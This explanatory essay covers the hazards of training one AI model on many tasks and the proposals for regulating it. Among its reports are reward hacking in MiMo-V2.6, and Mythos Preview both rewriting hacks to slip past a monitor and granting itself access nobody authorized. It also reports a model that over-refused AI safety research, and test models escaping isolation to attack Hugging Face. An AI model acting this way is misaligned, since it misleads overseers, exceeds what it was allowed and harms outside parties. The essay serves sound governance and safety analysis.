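# Hazards from training one AI model on many tasks, and how to regulate them

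## What multi-task training is and what could go wrong

Multi-task training means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model on several tasks at once. A developer may list the tasks, or may collect data so broad that it contains many tasks nobody has listed. This can produce a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it to do. A narrow model does one task or a small family of tasks, such as reading chest X-rays. Some writers fear that a model with many abilities could have powers or habits its makers never intended, and they disagree about what governments should do.

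### One model, many tasks

In this field, a task is a job with a way of scoring the answers, such as choosing a steering angle from a picture of a road. The score comes from a loss function, a formula that measures how wrong an answer is. If the right steering angle is 12 degrees and the model gives 10, the loss might be the square of the difference, which is 4. The model is a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters, which researchers write collectively as θ. Training changes the parameters little by little to reduce the loss.

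Each task has its own loss, and tasks can affect one another only through shared parameters. In an early demonstration, Caruana (1997, *Multitask Learning*) trained small neural networks to steer a simulated car from a single row of 32 pixels. Some networks learned only steering, while another also learned eight other tasks, such as finding the left edge of the road and judging how bright its surface was. All nine tasks shared a middle layer of 16 units, and each had its own output. The nine-task network's steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best single-task run and 28% lower than the single-task average, although all the networks saw the same images. Performance on three of the nine tasks hardly changed.

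Caruana's explanation was that a shared layer can develop features (internal detectors for patterns in the data) that serve several tasks at once and that a network trained on any one of those tasks alone would not develop. Such features are helpful in his road-following network, but some people worry about a similar effect when multi-task training is done on a much larger scale.

Researchers write the aim of such training as a single sum:

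L(θ) = Σ wᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ(θ) is the loss on task i, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that task counts. *CRLoMTL* (2026), a paper on tasks that interfere with one another, gives this weighted sum as the standard objective. Developers either fix the weights in advance or compute them during training, and according to *Recon* (2023), a paper on the same problem, they often make them equal. A weight of zero drops the task. Training minimizes only the sum, so it can make the model worse at one task if the others improve enough.

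### When tasks help each other and when they hurt

Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. It is positive if it helps performance and negative if it harms it. A model with only two parameters can show both. In this example, there are two tasks, each with a weight of 1. Each task has a gradient, which is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that task's loss fastest, and training takes a small step in the opposite direction.

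Suppose task 1 has gradient g₁ = (1, 2) and task 2 has gradient g₂ = (2, 1). To a first approximation, a training step reduces the loss on task 1 in proportion to the inner product of g₁ and the gradient used in the step (the sum of the products of their matching entries). If the model trains on task 1 alone, the step uses g₁, and the inner product is 1×1 + 2×2 = 5. If it trains on both tasks together, the step uses the sum of the gradients, (3, 3), and the inner product is 1×3 + 2×3 = 9. Task 2 contributes the extra 4, which is the inner product of g₁ and g₂.

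Now let g₂ be (0, −3). The sum is (1, −1), and the figure for task 1 is 1×1 + 2×(−1) = −1, so task 1 gets worse. Task 2 improves by 3, so the total loss falls by 2 and the step counts as an improvement under the training objective. Doubling the weight on task 1 just shifts the harm to task 2, which now worsens by 3 while task 1 improves by 4.

Comparing 9 with 5 slightly overstates the benefit of joint training, because the joint step is also longer. With weights of one half, the 9 becomes 4.5. For a step of fixed length, a task's own gradient lowers the loss on that task's training examples fastest. But Caruana measured his gains on images that the networks had not been trained on, where better features help. In an earlier paper, he had attributed such gains to the way the gradients of the different tasks add up at the shared layer.

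It is uncertain how far the picture of two arrows explains failures in real networks. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when their inner product is negative, as in the second example, but adds that conflict alone does no harm. It argues that conflict becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is sharply curved, because a step then helps the dominant task less than the gradient suggests and hurts the weaker one more. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) calls the link between conflict and negative transfer "still poorly understood". *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs throughout training and found that the counts did not correlate well with performance. The arithmetic describes one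 step of training and is a poor guide to what a finished model will be good at.

### From lists of tasks to training on almost everything

In the 1990s, the extra tasks served a main one. Caruana also trained a network to rank pneumonia patients by their risk of dying, and had it predict 35 laboratory results only to help with that ranking. The results could not be inputs because they would not yet exist when a doctor had to decide whether to admit a patient, but learning to predict them could still improve the shared layer.

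By 2022 breadth had become a goal in itself. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented Gato, a system from the AI company DeepMind that learned 604 tasks with one set of 1.2 billion parameters. It could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The developers converted data from every task, including words and joint movements, into one stream of numbered units (tokens) and trained the network to predict the text and actions in it. Most of the tasks were control tasks, which Gato learned largely by imitating specialist programs that had each mastered one environment.

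Gato weights its tasks by each dataset's share of the training batches, rather than by a wᵢ in the loss function. DM Lab, a collection of 254 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and rooms, made up 9.35% of the data. The puzzle game Sokoban made up 1.33%, about 36 times the share of an average DM Lab task. Gato scored above half of the expert level on more than 450 of its tasks, but on Atari it still did worse than the single-task programs that had supplied its training data.

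Few models are now trained on a list of tasks like Gato's. The makers of language models begin with pre-training, in which the model predicts missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of text. Formally this is one task with one loss, but completing a sentence that begins "The French word for bread is" is a small exercise in translation, and the text contains countless other kinds of exercises. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, attribute the breadth of these models to the internal representation they build up to predict words, which they can then use for tasks they were never specifically trained on.

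Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. In one form of fine-tuning, called instruction tuning, the model learns from sample requests paired with good answers. The tasks can again be roughly listed, though the list is very long. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model for which the chip maker NVIDIA used over 7 million samples at this stage, covering database queries, web search, translation, customer service and much else.

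The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A task with its scorer is called an environment. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super jointly on 21 environments, including mathematics, coding, puzzles, operating a computer terminal and resisting users who try to talk the model out of its safety rules. The company writes that training on a single environment led to "severe regressions" on other tests. One reason to mix tasks, then, is to keep a model from losing what it has already learned. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that training on one dataset also raised some scores on other kinds of task, so the loss is not inevitable.

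The Chinese company Xiaomi trains models on a larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one reinforcement learning run that covered coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity. Each step used 1,568 prompts, with 16 attempts at each, and a software component kept the mix of tasks steady from batch to batch. The larger of the paper's two models has 1.02 trillion parameters, about 850 times as many as Gato.

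As more environments are added to a mixed run, each subject makes up a smaller part of any batch and its training signal weakens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives this as the reason NVIDIA followed its mixed run by training more than ten specialist models. NVIDIA then distilled these into a single student model, which made attempts in every subject while the matching specialist scored them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a later model. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares three ways of getting several subjects into one model, including a single mixed run and distillation. Because skills can be combined during a mixed run or later through distillation, anyone who wanted to limit how they are combined would have to watch more than one stage of development.

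They would also have to decide what to count. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports about 120,000 environments for coding alone, compared with NVIDIA's 21 for everything. The companies use the word "environment" differently. Xiaomi builds its coding environments from snapshots of software projects, whereas one of NVIDIA's can cover a whole type of problem.

### What "emergent" means

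Discussions of unintended abilities often use the word "emergent", which has at least three senses. In the loosest sense, an ability is emergent if nobody trained the model for it. Much of what a language model does would qualify, and most of that is harmless. In a second sense, an ability is emergent only if nobody predicted it before training. In the strictest sense, an ability is emergent only if it lets a model trained on many tasks do something that separate models, one for each task, could not do even together.

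Suppose a developer trains a model on English discussions of computer code and on French novels, and the model then explains a program in French. This ability is emergent only in the loose sense that nobody trained the model to do it. It was easy to predict, and a coding model combined with a translation model could do the same. Conversely, a company may train a skill on purpose and still misjudge how strong it will become.

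Fears about multi-task training usually assume the most demanding sense of the term. Yang, in *A random thought on multi-task learning and AI existential risks*, claims that harmless models might combine into something much more powerful than any of them. Yang compares the method to crossbreeding, which gave growers the seedless watermelon after better soil and cleaner water had brought only slight improvements. Testing Yang's claim properly would require training the separate models as well and comparing the results, as Caruana did with his steering networks. This would be difficult for the largest systems, because developing a single leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

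### Abilities and habits

A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its dispositions are what it tends to do. A dangerous capability is one that could help cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It matters even in a perfectly obedient model, because the person giving the orders may be a criminal. A harmful disposition, such as a tendency to cheat or deceive, can do damage even when every user means well, and it grows more serious as the model becomes more capable. Evaluators test for a capability by pushing the model to do its best, but to test for a disposition they have to see what the model does unprompted.

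Xiaomi's account of MiMo-V2.6 contains an example of each. The company deliberately trained the model to reproduce real security flaws, and the model learned to do it. Given a software project and a description of a bug, the model had to construct an input that triggered exactly that bug. *MiMo-V2.6* calls this a "foundational offensive-security skill" that underlies exploit development.

The model cheated on some programming tasks, which Xiaomi did not want. When it had to repair a fault in pytest, a tool for testing programs, it installed a newer release of pytest and read the published repair there. In other cases it downloaded the corrected file. The scorer checked only whether the repaired program passed its tests, so these shortcuts earned full reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Xiaomi responded by training the model on corrected versions of its own lapses, cutting off network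 access and using another AI agent to look for leaks in the environments. That agent found many ways to cheat that the company had not seen in training.

Neither example shows that mixing tasks is dangerous. The security skill came from training on security tasks, and a model trained only on coding could have learned the same shortcuts from the same carelessly designed scorer. The case against multi-task training requires an example of an ability or habit that appears because the model was trained on the tasks together.

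### Three views on regulation

Yang wants governments to begin thinking about regulating the combination of tasks itself, much as people see a need to regulate the crossbreeding of animals and plants. A second view is that training on many tasks is acceptable as long as developers test their models for dangerous capabilities during training and before release. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Wang and colleagues think the law should address uses and their effects rather than general-purpose models, because the same model can write children's stories and screen job applicants, and the risks of those two uses have little in common. A variant of this third view places the duties on the company that develops the model. Much of the disagreement is about facts. Restricting breadth makes sense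 if training on many tasks gives more than the separate tasks would, or if bad habits learned on one task spread to others, and even then only if narrow models or filtered training data would avoid the danger. Testing is worth relying on to the extent that someone can foresee a dangerous capability, or at least catch it in time. Any rule that applies to models needs a workable definition of a general-purpose model and a way to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Rules for uses or developers may partly avoid this difficulty.

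## The view that combining tasks is itself the danger

Yang wrote his essay in 2022, during a fellowship at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. He was answering AI researchers who doubt that AI can become dangerously powerful, because developers have limited data and computing power and still depend heavily on human input. He thinks they trust these limits too much. In his watermelon comparison, the soil and water stayed the same and only the crossing was new. If combining tasks can do something similar for AI, someone could build a much stronger system from the data and chips developers already have, even by accident.

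In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) gives a reason to worry about combining tasks. A chess program may find moves that its programmers could not have predicted, but it can only play chess. With a general-purpose model, even the range of things it can do is hard to predict. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and the model developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre attributes this to the many tasks contained in its training text. If he is right, developers who broaden a model's training cannot list everything it can do, and they may miss a dangerous ability because nobody thought to look for it. This is the best argument for treating breadth itself as a hazard, though it does not show how many of the unexpected abilities would be harmful.

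### An attempt to cross chat with chess

Yang tried to build one model that could chat and play chess, to find out how easily someone could combine two abilities. He chose these tasks because he expected them to have very little in common. For chess, he followed a published method for training a small four-layer network on expert players' moves from the website Lichess. For chat, he followed Microsoft's method for DialoGPT, which further trains a language model on Reddit conversations. He then joined the two parts by adding a few layers that both tasks shared.

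The model did both tasks badly. When he asked its name, it replied with something like "I am lala … blue …", and it could not beat him at chess, although he calls himself a beginner. He suggests that the tasks may have had too little knowledge in common, that he may have balanced their weights badly, and that a more complicated design might have worked better. He also trained the model for less than two hours on a single graphics processor.

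The short training alone could explain the failure, since a chatbot that cannot give a name has not yet learned to chat. Yang reports no scores for a chess-only or chat-only model with equally little training, so we cannot tell whether the tasks interfered with each other or the model just needed more training. The result is very weak evidence either way, and he admits that it does not support his argument. DeepMind's Gato, which he mentions, is better evidence that one model can hold unrelated skills, although it played Atari games worse than the specialist programs it learned from.

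If the model had worked, he would have trained one version on friendly Reddit comments and another on hostile ones, then had them play chess against each other. He thought that consistent wins for the friendly version would suggest that a model of this kind is aligned, meaning that it acts in line with human interests. That doesn't follow, because a hostile chatbot can lose at chess and remain hostile. The match would still have been a useful test of whether changing a model's manners also changes an unrelated skill.

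### What breeders do, and what the law says about it

The seedless watermelon is an odd example of an accident, because anyone who knew the chromosome counts could have predicted it. Yang recounts that the Japanese scientist H. Kihara used pollen from a plant with 22 chromosomes per cell to fertilize a plant with 44. Each parent passes on half, so the offspring have 33, which is three sets of 11. Three sets cannot pair off evenly when the plant reproduces, so its fruit has no seeds. The watermelon also lost an ability, whereas Yang fears that combining tasks will produce a new one.

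The Africanized honeybee would have been a better example for him, because it is a cross between two useful animals that did go wrong. In the 1950s a researcher in Brazil brought in African bees, hoping to breed a bee that would make more honey in the tropics. Some swarms escaped and crossed with the local European bees, and their aggressive descendants spread through much of the Americas.

Even so, breeding and joint training work differently. A cross reshuffles genes that the parents already have, and the breeder picks the best offspring. Joint training repeatedly adjusts every shared parameter to improve performance across the whole set of tasks, so it could find solutions that no reshuffling would. In this respect the analogy understates what joint training can do. But joint training can also make a model worse at one task to improve it at another. Merging two finished models would be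 closer to a cross than training one model on two tasks. Breeding tells us very little about how often combining tasks would produce a dangerous model.

Yang also assumes that people see a need to regulate crossbreeding. For plants, this is only partly true, since neither the European Union's rules nor Canada's treat crossing as dangerous in itself. The EU's main law on genetically modified organisms, Directive 2001/18, depends on the breeder's method. It covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. It does not cover ordinary crosses or chromosome doubling, which breeders use to obtain the 44-chromosome parent of a seedless watermelon. Canada's rules on plants with novel traits depend on the result. They apply when a plant has a trait that is new to its species in Canada and could affect the environment, whether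 the breeder used crossing, chemical mutation or genetic engineering. A conventional cross can therefore need approval, but only because of the new plant's traits.

A government that wanted to act on Yang's worry would face the same choice between regulating method and regulating results. A rule about method could limit how many tasks a developer may combine. It would apply before training starts, when there is no model to steal or misuse, but it would cover Caruana's nine-task steering network and exempt a narrow model built to break into computers. A rule about results would cover the hacking model instead, but only after somebody noticed the dangerous trait in a model that already existed.

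No country is known to directly restrict combining tasks in training. The more developed proposals would do so only indirectly, by discouraging putting every ability into one system or by limiting the computation that goes into it.

### Broad ability from separate systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that society could have AI with very broad abilities without building any single system that has them all. At the time, many people who worried about advanced AI pictured one agent that would improve itself, learn to do everything and pursue its own goals. Drexler instead pictured a large collection of services, each doing a task for a client, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Some services would coordinate the work of others. One would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything.

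Splitting tasks among separate systems gives developers more ways to keep control. They can test each system on its own, restrict the information it receives, train it only for its job and leave it unchanged between upgrades. They can also have one system criticize another's proposals. Drexler thinks that strongly optimizing a system for a limited task makes it safer, because this discourages it from spending effort on anything else, including plans for world domination.

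A limited task can call for broad knowledge. Drexler gives the example of translation. A very good translation system would benefit from training on an enormous range of text and from knowing a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but it would only turn one text into another. This system is suspect by Yang's standard, because its training contains countless tasks, but safe by Drexler's, because its job has clear limits.

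Drexler suggests guidelines for developers, not a statute, so there is no legal trigger, enforcer or list of exemptions. Developers would apply the approach from the design stage onwards. He expects them to accept it readily because he believes it describes what they already do and would not slow them down. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reviewer who had discussed the model with Drexler several times considered the ideas important but was skeptical about many of the conclusions.

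The industry has since moved towards broader models. Drexler wrote that it would be surprising if any single network design were best for choosing Go moves, recognizing faces and translating French. Gato's weak Atari results suggest he may still be right about "best", but developers have often preferred one model that does many things well enough. Even NVIDIA distilled its specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra into a single model. Customers also have a reason to prefer this, since one capable agent may be more useful than a set of limited tools for an open-ended job with little supervision.

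Drexler saw no compelling practical reason to build such agents, but he thought people would probably build them unless someone prevented it. He accepted that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that the services could help criminals, and that they could behave unexpectedly when combined. The last point matters most for someone with Yang's fears, because if dangerous abilities can arise from combining skills, they might also arise when a manager program combines several narrow systems. Drexler answers that developers could see and test the connections between separate parts more easily than they could inspect the inside of one large network.

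### Legal limits on general and autonomous systems

Aguirre would rely on law. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, does tasks it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, which for a general model means a broad range of tasks. By his classification, a self-driving car is strong in autonomy but not generality, GPT-4 is strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong in intelligence but not generality.

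His rules are stricter for systems that have more of these properties. The main document in this scheme is a safety case, a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
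| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, plus features such as a permanent off switch |
| Above either compute cap | Ban until states agree to lift the cap | Ban until states agree to lift the cap |

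The caps in the last row are 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, no developer had trained a model with that much computation. He would add up the computation behind every network that contributes to an answer, so a company could not avoid the cap by splitting a big model into smaller ones.

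He would enforce the caps through the specialized chips that large models need. Only a few companies can make these chips, and they could build in security features that verify a chip's location, block connections to chips that are not on an approved list, and disable the chip when its license runs out. Under his plan, the United States would first ask companies to halt any training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Later, an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would take over much of the supervision and could raise or lower the caps.

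Because regulation takes years, he wants legislatures to change liability rules first. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers had not been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system is weak, passive, narrow or reliably controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to keep their models narrow, although combining tasks would remain legal. Of the developed proposals, this provision comes closest to what Yang asked for. In August 2026 the website *Keep The Future Human* still advocated compute oversight, compute caps and stricter liability.

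The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, wants states to stop much sooner. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Its Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Governments would limit the scale of training by FLOP thresholds and check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. These limits would apply during research and training, before there is a finished model to test. The team wants people to keep access to AI applications that are already in use and safe.

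A FLOP threshold measures how much training a model receives, not how many tasks it learns, so the treaty belongs to this view only loosely. The MIRI staff who wrote it fear very capable general systems, which developers currently build with huge amounts of computation. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they say that they are not policy experts and present their proposals as a preliminary starting point. They also note that nuclear arms control grew out of several separate agreements over decades.

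### What people would give up

Aguirre argues that narrow tools can provide most of the benefits of broad models, in reply to the objection that limiting broad models would delay medical and scientific advances. AlphaFold, for example, needed about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He argues that we already have biologists and physicists, and that they need better tools. Under a compute cap, developers could also use perhaps half their computation for general training and the rest to make the model excellent in one field. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks people can still get the benefits of more powerful systems later, once someone has shown how to build them safely, whereas they may not be able to undo a disaster.

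The strength of this argument depends on how many problems resemble the one AlphaFold solved. Predicting the shape of a protein is a well-defined task with a clear right answer. Aguirre himself mentions driving as a harder case. It looks like a narrow task, and fairly small systems can do it reasonably well, but he thinks a car needs extensive knowledge of the world before it is reliable enough to be safe. Drexler says much the same about translation. If many valuable narrow jobs need broad training, a rule against broad training would prevent far more useful work than a rule against giving one system many jobs, and would rule out some of the tools that Aguirre and Drexler want people to have.

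The argument for waiting also has a gap, because it depends on the danger from more general systems being large and delay being mostly an inconvenience. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or who has a disease that faster research might cure, will weigh the danger against the delay differently.

### Rival states and blurred boundaries

Another objection is that a country that restrains its own developers may fall behind a rival. Aguirre answers that nobody would control a superintelligence, so a country that won the race would gain nothing from it. He hopes the United States and China will reach this conclusion independently, then use an agreement to make sure the other side also holds back. The history he cites only partly supports his view. Armies have not bred cloned soldiers because they chose not to, and he concedes that major powers have rarely been stopped from developing a technology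 they strongly wanted.

The treaty's drafters take a similar position. Abecassis compares the treaty to a defensive alliance and points to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. This comparison assumes that governments already agree about the threat. In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Drexler avoids this problem by not asking anyone to slow down, but his guidelines would do little to restrain a government or company that decided to build a dangerous agent anyway.

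The hardest objection to regulating breadth is that its boundaries are unclear. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games, as an example of strong generality. But DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each game. The learning method was general but each trained network played only one game, so a regulator would have to decide whether the law applies to the method or the network. Aguirre also observes that pushing a system very far in one of his three properties tends to increase the others. It may be hard to build a highly capable general model that nobody could easily turn into an autonomous agent. He also thinks a model with expert knowledge of viruses probably deserves strict rules even if it is narrow and takes no actions. That exception is sensible, but it means regulators cannot decide how strictly to regulate a model from its breadth alone.

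This is why he also wants the caps on computation. He acknowledges that they are crude, because computation is only a rough guide to ability, and ability is only a rough guide to risk. But regulators can count operations far more easily than they can measure generality.

Yang denied that limits on computation would be enough, and more efficient training could weaken them. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for the most capable models, developers could match a 10²⁷ FLOP model with about 10²⁶ FLOP after two and a half years and about 10²⁵ after five. They could then reach the forbidden level of ability with a hundredth of the computation the cap allows, whether the savings came from combining tasks or from some other improvement. Scher and colleagues likewise accept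 that new methods could make their treaty less effective. Aguirre responds that the agency can lower the cap. But hardware is also becoming cheaper and faster, so a lower cap would apply to smaller and smaller groups of chips, and perhaps eventually to single ones. He allows that the amount of computation could one day become largely irrelevant, and that regulators would then have to judge models by their capabilities or risks.

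## The view that dangerous capabilities should be tested for during training

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues in detail for testing models rather than limiting their breadth. It covers "frontier" models, which are highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon. Some of the writers worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which the proposed rules would bind.

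A dangerous capability can arise in training without anyone planning or predicting it, and the developer may not notice. After release, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models can spread quickly, and people who get a copy may be able to get around its safeguards. These are reasons to test early, while the developer has the only copy and can still retrain or shelve the model, because it cannot recall copies that other people already have.

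Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from their proposal, even dangerous ones. They mention a drug-discovery system that researchers set to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, which produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. In their view, the harm from a model built for such a purpose is intended or at least foreseeable, so legislators can write a targeted rule against it, and existing laws should already cover people who build one deliberately. With a general-purpose model, nobody knows in advance which dangers to write rules about. The example is imperfect, because the system was built to find medicines and the researchers repurposed it. But the reasoning shows how someone can care about breadth without thinking it harmful in itself, since broader training gives testers more to check.

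Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, add that the riskiest cases will combine several dangerous capabilities. They list nine, including cyberattack, deception, long-term planning and self-proliferation, which means escaping the developer's control and running elsewhere. A model that finds software flaws is a hazard, but it could do much more with each flaw if it could also plan for weeks and deceive the people watching it. This makes Yang's worry more concrete, although abilities can be dangerous together even if joint training didn't help create them. One model also doesn't need to have them all, since a criminal can supply a missing skill, hire someone who has it or use another AI system. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone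 misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions.

### Notice to a regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's compute threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

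The United States has no comparable national law. States have acted first, California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. California's law, in force since January 2026, does not require notice of a training run. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to register with the state, so the regulator will know who they are but not necessarily what they are training. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed both registration and reports on the development process. OpenAI now says it wants binding national rules too. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory requirements based on what models can do.

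A notice is of limited use if it leaves out what the developer is teaching the model. The EU Act requires developers to record some of this information. They must document the tasks a model is meant to perform, the sources of its training data and how they selected and filtered that data, and they must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. But a list of intended tasks cannot include unintended abilities, and developers do not need approval for the list.

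### Review of the tasks and data

Any check on the combination of tasks would have to happen at this stage, and so far companies do this work under their own policies. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of this work for Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at software engineering and cybersecurity made it better than earlier models at getting around restrictions. Before training, Anthropic checked its reinforcement learning environments for ways to earn reward by cheating and for instructions that did not match what the scorer rewarded. The company found and fixed many faults, but it missed others and trained the model on them. It has not measured how many faults the check catches.

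Anthropic also looked for environments that might teach a model to seek power. It scored them on whether they encouraged goals extending far beyond the task and on whether gaining resources or influence would help the model earn reward. None scored highly, and staff who examined the highest-scoring ones found nothing worrying.

During training, automated monitors read the model's attempts. When Anthropic tested the monitors on known bad examples, they caught about 90% of the reward hacks and all the datasets that earlier research had linked to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere. They did not reliably catch one hack, in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that the scorer accepts it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks to disguise them. With up to ten rounds of attempts and access to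 the monitor's reasoning, it got the monitor to rate about 40% of them below the level for a severe problem. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard, because it does not train its models to get past the monitors.

These checks mainly cover single environments and single attempts, so they could miss harm that comes from the mix. Anthropic recognizes that each training example may look harmless while an unbalanced collection of them teaches a bad habit. In one mild case it describes, a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced the refusals to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behavior, which had made the model wary of requests written in a certain style.

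More seriously, Mythos Preview sometimes got around obstacles in ways nobody had authorized, for example by giving itself more access. Anthropic attributes this mainly to accidental generalization, which it would not expect to see directly in the training data. Anthropic's staff did not know how risky the model was when they first began using it inside the company.

Anthropic responded by adding environments to the task mix that tempted the model to take extra access, make destructive changes or go beyond its instructions, and penalized it when it did. The model earned no reward for finishing the task in these environments, because that might have taught it to do the same things more covertly. This case shows that a developer can manage a task mix deliberately, but Anthropic did so only after its staff had seen the bad behavior in real work. In August 2026 the company also paused its higher-risk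 reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A pause like this lets a developer suspend part of the mix without stopping all training.

### Tests on intermediate versions

As training goes on, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test. Shevlane and colleagues would begin before training, by testing previous models and small experimental ones to forecast how the planned model will turn out. During training, researchers would test for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. If they found something worrying, they could study how it arose, train a smaller model instead, or change the data, the design or the training tasks. The change would have to remove the underlying problem, because a model can learn to score better on a test without becoming safer.

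The EU Act turns part of this proposal into law. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and reduce the risks, including any that come from development. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives more detail. Its signatories promise quick tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. They do a fuller assessment before release. California lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, but they must publish and follow them.

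Companies' safety policies also typically provide for testing models during training, as well as before and after release, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. But documents written for regulators can be narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under both the Californian and the EU law, applies its risk assessment to released models and only in some cases to models the company uses internally.

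Waiting until release to test a model for dangerous capabilities can be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in an environment it believed to be isolated. They broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. One had never been released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The British government's AI Security Institute now thinks risks are emerging earlier, during development. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers to help write best practice but says it does not seek to impose requirements.

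### Conditions for continuing a run

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. A second reason for concern, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests. OpenAI also set a standing rule that staff should pause an activity if monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the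 monitored models.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general condition, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of document Aguirre wanted before release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the use of safety cases to development, including training and fine-tuning.

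OpenAI's proposal addresses the mix of training tasks directly. Developers would review their datasets by hand and with AI agents, and adjust their scorers to penalize cheating, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated scorers would not see a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, because a model could learn to hide bad intentions from them. Developers can easily expose this working by mistake, as Anthropic did when a technical error showed it to the scoring software in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning attempts. The proposal would also have developers keep records that nobody can alter and use monitors that can stop a training run automatically.

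According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist would approve a run. The blogger would like the board and technical staff to have a veto as well. All three approvers work for the developer. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, although a model acquires much of its breadth in pre-training.

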